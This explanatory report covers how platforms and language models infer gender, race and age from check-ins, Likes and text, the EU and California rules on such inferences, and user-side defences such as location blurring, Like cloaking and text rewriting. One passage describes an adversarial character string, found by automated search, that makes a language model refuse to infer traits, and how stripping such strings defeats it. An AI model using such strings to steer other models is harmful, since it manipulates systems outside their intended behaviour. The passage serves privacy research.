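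The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that the AI exception would still weaken protection for inferred traits in large, opaque systems. The worry is reasonable, because a language model can infer ethnicity from ordinary text without storing any label that its developer could find and delete. But the leaked draft withheld the exception from anyone whose purpose requires sensitive data. If the final law keeps that limit, a company couldn't use the exception to build a race classifier.

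On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and adds safeguards for sensitive data used in AI training and biometric checks. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), however, the Council's text would presume that a company has a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". This could matter more for age and gender than for ethnic origin, since companies often rely on legitimate interest to process ordinary data. noyb, a campaign group, calls the change "digital expropriation", but the text still refers to people's right to object.

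The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its members received a first draft report in July and have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early December, the Parliament's talks were on hold because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Final negotiations with the Council can't start until the Parliament has a position. *OT* therefore remains the law, though the Parliament could still try to reopen the definition.

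### Whether nearly all data would become sensitive

The leaked draft responded to a real difficulty. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, criticises the draft but concedes that the present rule is hard to apply, because AI can make almost any data relevant to a sensitive trait. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* gives the everyday examples of a bookshop's orders, which could reveal a customer's politics, and a grocer's orders for gluten-free food, which could reveal an illness. The Meta ruling adds to the problem, because one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under Article 9 if the company processes it all together. The institute expects businesses to respond by asking for "explicit consent" to the most mundane activities, in requests that people would soon click through without reading.

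It proposes looking mainly at the purpose of the processing. Article 9 would cover data inherently linked to a sensitive trait, such as health records, and any processing meant to record or infer such a trait or to treat people differently because of it. An app could then use Robin's taqueria tag to suggest other taquerias without special conditions, but to guess Robin's ethnicity from the tag it would need an exception, such as Robin's explicit consent.

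This seems a better test than the one in the leaked draft, because it protects people who have disclosed nothing whenever a company tries to guess their traits. It has two weaknesses. It's unclear whether the new rule would apply to Facebook's delivery system, which could skew adverts by race without anyone intending to infer race. A history full of clinic visits is also dangerous if it leaks or a company sells it, whatever an app's original reason for storing it.

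The institute also wants a new exception for detecting and correcting bias. Without one, a European auditor who estimates people's ethnicity to check adverts for discrimination may need the explicit consent of everyone in the audience.

### California's right to see inferences

California regulates inferences whether or not the trait is sensitive. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, defines personal information to include any inference that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that people can request inferences that a business generated itself, unless the business shows that an exception applies. Such opinions don't bind courts, though courts usually give them weight.

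The opinion covers inferences from public sources, even though the act exempts public information itself. If a business used Robin's public tags to label Robin "female, 18 to 24, Hispanic", it would have to reveal all three guesses on request. It could withhold its algorithm if that was a trade secret. The rule excludes inferences that the business doesn't use for a profile, such as a full postal code worked out to deliver a parcel.

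The right is broad, but to use it Robin has to know that the business exists and send it a request. The opinion doesn't stop the business from guessing. The act's ordinary right to deletion covers only information collected from the consumer, so the business may be able to keep its guesses after a deletion request. California's Delete Act goes further for data brokers. Since August 2026, they have had to process requests to delete any personal information related to a person.

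Amendments that took effect in 2023 added a right to correct inaccurate information and a category of "sensitive personal information", which includes racial or ethnic origin and locations precise to within 1,850 feet, the same radius as in the federal order against Mobilewalla. People can tell a business to limit its use of such data, but only if the business handles the data to infer characteristics, so California already has a version of the European Law Institute's purpose test. The category excludes information that people have made public, so it probably wouldn't cover Robin's tags.

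Since January 2026, California regulations have also required many businesses to assess the risks before using automated processing to infer traits such as a person's health, interests or economic situation from their presence at a sensitive location. Sensitive locations include clinics and places of worship.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Seeing an inference is of little use to people who can't contest it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law leaves people without a good way to do so. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker in practice than their rights over data they supplied.

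Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the gap to earlier CJEU rulings. In 2014 the court held that the legal analysis in an asylum applicant's file was not itself personal data. In 2017 it held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let the candidate fix wrong answers afterwards. They conclude that the court sees data protection law as a check on what goes into a decision, not on whether the conclusion is sound.

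The right to correction works well for a plain label, such as X's "male", but less well for a score. If Robin's gym tag is accurate, Robin has no input to correct. If the company has then recorded a 75% probability that Robin is a woman, it can argue that the figure was a fair estimate from the evidence, even if Robin is a man.

The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify:

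- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. A lender that used places of worship to estimate applicants' ethnicity would presumably fail on the first two points, even if its model were accurate. Because the test applies to a particular conclusion and its use, it largely avoids the objection that everything becomes sensitive. The bookshop could keep its order records, and would have to provide a justification only if it or someone else drew a high-risk conclusion from them.

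The third point would be hard to enforce, because a company that copied DeepCity could cite its AUC of 0.95, and a regulator would have to discover that the test labels may have leaked into the model. The right also wouldn't cover many guesses. For example, a gender label that only affects which posts someone sees probably isn't part of an important decision, even if the person objects to it. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business.

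The EU has not adopted the proposal, but two later rulings on credit scoring have narrowed the gap. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. That case concerned an Austrian woman refused a phone contract of about €10 a month. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. These rulings would help Robin if an inferred trait led to an automated refusal of a loan, but not if it only determined which adverts Robin saw.

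## How far users can hide the signal

Most legal rights over inferences let Robin see or contest an estimate after a company has made it. To prevent the estimate, Robin would have to withhold the evidence or make it less informative.

### What shared locations expose

In *Privacy Leakage of Location Sharing in Mobile Social Networks*, Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a stranger could learn about people's movements from their social apps. For three weeks, an app logged the GPS positions of 30 volunteers on a university campus. The volunteers' check-ins and location tags on Weibo and Renren, two Chinese social networks, revealed 16% of the places in these logs.

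"People nearby" features in WeChat, Momo and Skout revealed 33%. They show only a rough distance to another user, but a stranger can work out that user's position by combining distances from several points. In earlier work, the team placed over half of the WeChat users it tracked to within 60 metres. The features also revealed 65% of each volunteer's three most visited places, compared with 38% for check-ins. Someone who never tags a place may therefore expose more by looking for people nearby than someone who often tags places.

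The team tested what such partial records reveal using five months of Wi-Fi logs from 98 campus hotspots and 22,843 users. It trained a classifier on half of the users to learn which hotspots people with each trait tended to use. For the other half, the classifier correctly predicted gender 73% of the time and education level 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for each when always guessing the most common answer.

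These scores may be somewhat high. In the paper's test on a sample of 2,000 users, the same kind of classifier scored only 62% for gender, though it had less data to learn from. A slower method, which looked for people who had visited the same places in the same order, scored 73% on that sample. A campus is also an unusual setting. If some of the hotspots were in single-sex dormitories, one connection could reveal a student's gender, which few places in a city would do.

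Sharing less often did little to hide gender. When the team simulated users who shared only 20% of their locations, the F1 score for gender fell from 0.65 to 0.61, while the score for education fell from 0.74 to 0.54. One likely reason is that places people visit regularly still show up when some visits are left out at random. If Robin posted about each gym visit with a probability of 20%, a gym that Robin visited ten times would still have an 89% chance of appearing at least once. Never posting about the gym would work better, but Robin would have to know that the gym was what gave the information away.

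### SmartMask

Li and colleagues built SmartMask, a modified version of Android, to make that choice automatically. It gives each place a low, medium or high privacy level based on the type of place, how often the user visits, how long they stay, and the time of day. Users set a few levels themselves, and a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions learned from examples) extends their preferences to other places.

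When an app asks for the phone's position, SmartMask alters it according to how sensitive the place is. For places of low or medium sensitivity, it shifts the position by a random distance or changes the size of the circle that marks it. For highly sensitive places, which usually include home and work, it reports the nearest less sensitive public place, such as a shopping mall.

The team applied this strategy to the Wi-Fi data with blurs of different sizes.

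| Blur radius | Gender accuracy | Education accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| 100 m | 57% | 62% |
| 300 m | 56% | 61% |
| 500 m | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 m | 47% | 51% |

Most of the protection came from the first 100 metres of distortion, which is enough to mistake one campus building for its neighbour. Location services seemed to remain useful. In a trial with 15 volunteers, SmartMask kept 90% of their usefulness, compared with 52% for blurring every place at random. But these figures exclude the most visited places, where SmartMask distorts the position most.

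The team did not test race, for which a blur of this size would probably help much less. In a segregated city, the signal comes from the neighbourhood, and a mall near Robin's home may well be in a neighbourhood with a similar racial make-up. Random shifts also average out. If the phone drew a new shift of about 500 metres for each request, the average of 100 requests from the same café would typically be within about 50 metres of it. A fixed substitute such as the mall avoids this problem.

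SmartMask also can't hide a place that Robin names. If Robin picks the gym from a list of venues and posts it, the app doesn't need the phone's coordinates.

### Sharing the type of venue

Robin could instead post "at a gym" without saying which one. Pang and Zhang tested this with DeepCity, their method for inferring traits from Instagram check-ins. They replaced each venue with one of 381 categories, and in some tests they also removed the hour of the visit. The tests covered New York, Los Angeles and London.

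| Information in each check-in | Gender (AUC) | Race (macro-F1) | Age (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact venue and hour | 0.95 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Exact venue | 0.82–0.83 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Category and hour | 0.71–0.73 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Category | 0.68 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.34–0.35 |

Pang and Zhang conclude that sharing categories of places can give users better privacy. For age, the protection is almost complete, because the score falls nearly to the 0.33 expected from guessing. Race remains somewhat predictable, because its score stays above the 0.31 or so that would result from putting everyone in the largest group. A category hides the neighbourhood but can still be a clue, as "taqueria" might be for Robin.

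Coarser sharing probably hides gender less well than the table shows. Leakage of the test users' labels may have inflated the starting figure of 0.95, and merging venues into categories would reduce that leakage as well as the real signal. If the true starting figure was nearer 0.8, coarser sharing removed less than half as much signal as the table shows.

An AUC of 0.68 still leaves a weak signal. Under the bell-curve assumption used for earlier results, a cutoff midway between the two groups' averages would classify about 63% of women and men correctly. The signal is poor evidence of Robin's gender, but an advertiser could use it to reach an audience with somewhat more women than men.

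### Cloaking chosen Likes

Likes are harder to blur, because a user has either liked a page or not. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) proposed a "cloaking device" that would hide selected Likes from a platform's model while keeping them visible to friends.

The device works because each Like adds a weight to a user's score for a trait. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach women and targets users who score above 1.5. Robin scores 1.9, including 0.3 from liking a radio station's page and 0.2 from liking a bakery's. Hiding both Likes lowers the score to 1.4, which removes Robin from the audience. The device finds the smallest set of Likes to hide by removing those with the largest weights first.

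Chen and colleagues used the same source of Facebook data and the same modelling method as Kosinski and colleagues. They treated the 10% of users with the highest scores for a trait as targeted. To avoid being targeted, these users had to hide 7.5 Likes on average, or about 2% to 3% of their Likes. The average was about 10 both for being a woman and for being 37 or older.

Users had to hide more Likes to stop a correct inference than a wrong one. Among users targeted as 37 or older, those who were that old had to hide 13 Likes, while younger users had to hide 6. Muslims had to hide 28 Likes to stop the model from targeting them as Muslim, while people it had wrongly targeted as Muslim had to hide 3. People with a trait tend to show it in many Likes, so hiding a few still leaves many that reveal it.

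The test is also easy to pass, because a user counts as hidden as soon as the score leaves the top 10%. About 62% of the users were women. With the AUC of 0.93 that Kosinski and colleagues reported for gender, and the bell-curve assumption, a user just below the cutoff would still have about a 99% chance of being a woman. She would not be shown an advert aimed at the top 10%, but a platform labelling every user would still label her correctly.

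### How a platform can undo cloaking

A platform could offer users a cloaking button and still make it nearly useless by training a different model. Chen and colleagues tried naive Bayes, which treats every Like as independent evidence. If Robin likes three pages about the same football club, naive Bayes counts the club three times, so hiding one page leaves most of the evidence in place. With this model, the average number of Likes a user had to hide rose from 7.5 to 51, and for women it rose from 10 to 321. In a longer draft under the same title, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) report that the switch reduced accuracy only slightly, with an AUC about 5% lower on average when gender is excluded.

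Even a platform that changes nothing will gradually recover the trait from new Likes. Goethals, Matz and colleagues simulated this in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) by setting aside half of each user's Likes and adding them back after cloaking. Of the users who had cloaked "male", 57.6% were still hidden after their Likes grew by 10%, and 21.5% after their Likes doubled.

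The team's remedy was to hide whole groups of related pages, including any the user liked later. It sorted the pages into 50 groups by which ones the same people tended to like. With this method, 86.6% of the "male" users stayed hidden after their Likes doubled.

One user in the study, whom the team calls John, had 88 Likes, and the model predicted that he was a Republican. Hiding two pages, "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", removed that prediction at first, but it returned after he added 87 new Likes. Hiding the groups of Likes that contained those two pages kept him below the cutoff for the prediction, but left the platform with 149 of his 175 Likes for recommendations, instead of 173. Across all users, hiding Likes made predictions of personality slightly worse, most of all when users hid their gender.

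Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the platform's cooperation. They argue that companies might offer it to keep users from opting out altogether. But the platform would still hold the hidden Likes, and what users choose to hide could itself be a clue.

Without such a tool, people would have to identify the revealing Likes themselves, which seems difficult. In an experiment by Hagenbach and Salas (2025), participants chose which facts to disclose to a naive Bayes algorithm that tried to guess one of their characteristics. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants notice correlations they would have missed, but it also led them to overthink, and on balance they chose the best strategy less often.

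### Rewriting text

Software that deletes names, ages and other explicit details leaves many subtler clues in a text, and language models have inferred gender from chat histories filtered this way. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove those clues before the user posts anything.

The TRACE method starts with a small language model that marks the words that most influence a guess about the trait. A larger model then makes the guess and writes out its reasoning step by step. It uses the marked words and the reasoning to rewrite the text in more general terms. TRACE repeats this until the guess becomes uncertain, for up to five rounds.

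In one example, a self-described "bloke in Montreal" recalls a teenage obsession with James Bond. The rewritten text describes "a person in a city" who loved some famous films, and the model's prediction of the writer's gender changes from male to female.

Rewriting real Reddit comments cut GPT-4o's accuracy across several traits from 79% to 30%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73% to 33%. Judging by the percentages, this test seems to have had only about 70 labels, but results on two larger sets of synthetic comments were similar. Newer models would probably infer more from the rewritten comments.

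Protection varied greatly by trait. With Llama-2-13B, an older open model, as the attacker, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, from 79% to 53% for gender and from 36% to 24% for age. A model with no clues will almost never guess someone's city correctly but will guess gender correctly about half the time, so 53% is close to the lowest accuracy that any rewriting could achieve for gender without misleading the model.

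Yan and colleagues had a language model judge the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented content. The scores were between 81% and 87%, slightly below those of an earlier rewriting method that protected users less in most tests. The scores may overstate how well the rewrites preserve the original posts, since a post about Bond that no longer mentions Bond has lost much of its point. The loss would be greater in a chat with a doctor or a chatbot, where the right advice might depend on Robin's age.

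The team also tried keeping the original text and adding a string of characters that makes a language model refuse to answer. A program finds the string by trial and error, changing a few characters at a time and keeping any change that makes a refusal more likely. This cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57% to zero, but accuracy rose to 34% when GPT-4o first removed odd strings from the text. The search needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so the team could not run it on GPT-4o or Gemini. Someone who wants to profile Robin can choose a model that the string doesn't affect.

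### The limits of differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how far one person's record can change a published result, has a formal definition that shows why it can't stop these inferences. It requires that, for any possible result,

P(result with Robin's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Robin's record)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including Robin can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

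Suppose a platform has 100,000 women and 100,000 men who have stated their gender, and 6,000 of the women and 2,000 of the men have tagged Robin's gym. To satisfy the definition with an ε of 0.1, the platform can add random noise to each count with a standard deviation of about 14. Nobody could tell from the published counts whether Robin had tagged the gym. But anyone could still calculate from them that the tag is three times as common among women, give or take 2%. Someone who sees Robin's public tag can use that ratio to raise their estimate of the probability that Robin is a woman from 50% to 75%, just as they could without the noise.

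*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) discusses the same problem with Likes that correlate with sensitive traits. It attributes the user's loss of privacy to the public Likes, not to the analysis that found the correlation. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, which counts an inference as a breach only if the person's own record caused it (*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*). That is less satisfying for Robin, who could not have known what the gym would reveal until someone did the analysis.

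Some researchers have tried to protect the pattern as well. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) defines privacy for facts about a whole dataset or population, such as how common a sensitive trait is. That could help an organisation publish data without revealing those facts, but it would not stop a platform from using a pattern it has found in its own data.

Adding noise on Robin's own phone would be more effective. If the phone randomised its answer to "has this user tagged the gym?" with the same ε of 0.1, the answer could raise the odds that Robin had tagged it by a factor of at most 1.105, so a probability of 50% would rise to no more than 52.5%. The platform could still estimate totals over many users, but the answer would be of little use for recommending anything to Robin, and Robin could not use this method to tell friends where to meet.

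### Protection against the public, an app and the platform

These measures act at different points, so each one protects Robin from only some observers. The table covers the case where the platform receives everything Robin posts and can log Robin's activity.

| Measure | Other users and strangers | An app that reads the phone's location | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting fewer places | Helps if Robin omits the revealing ones | No effect | Little effect if it also logs location |
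| SmartMask | Hides coordinates, but not a venue that Robin names | Hides exact places, but often not the neighbourhood | Same as for an app |
| Posting only the venue's category | Weakens guesses about gender and race, and nearly prevents guesses about age | No effect | No effect if it stores the exact venue |
| Cloaking Likes | No effect, since the Likes stay visible | No effect | Works only if the platform cooperates |
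| Rewriting text | Hides location well and gender fairly well | No effect | Same as for strangers, if Robin rewrites before uploading |
| Differential privacy in published statistics | Hides Robin's record, but not the pattern | Same as for strangers | No effect |

Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's models to rewrite text, which means sending the original to another company. A model on Robin's own device would avoid that.

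The platform is the hardest observer to hide from because much of its evidence comes from ordinary use. OpenAI's age estimates draw on how old an account is and when it is active, and neither rewriting nor masking changes those. What Robin's friends disclose about themselves can also reveal Robin's traits, and Robin has no setting that hides the friends' profiles.
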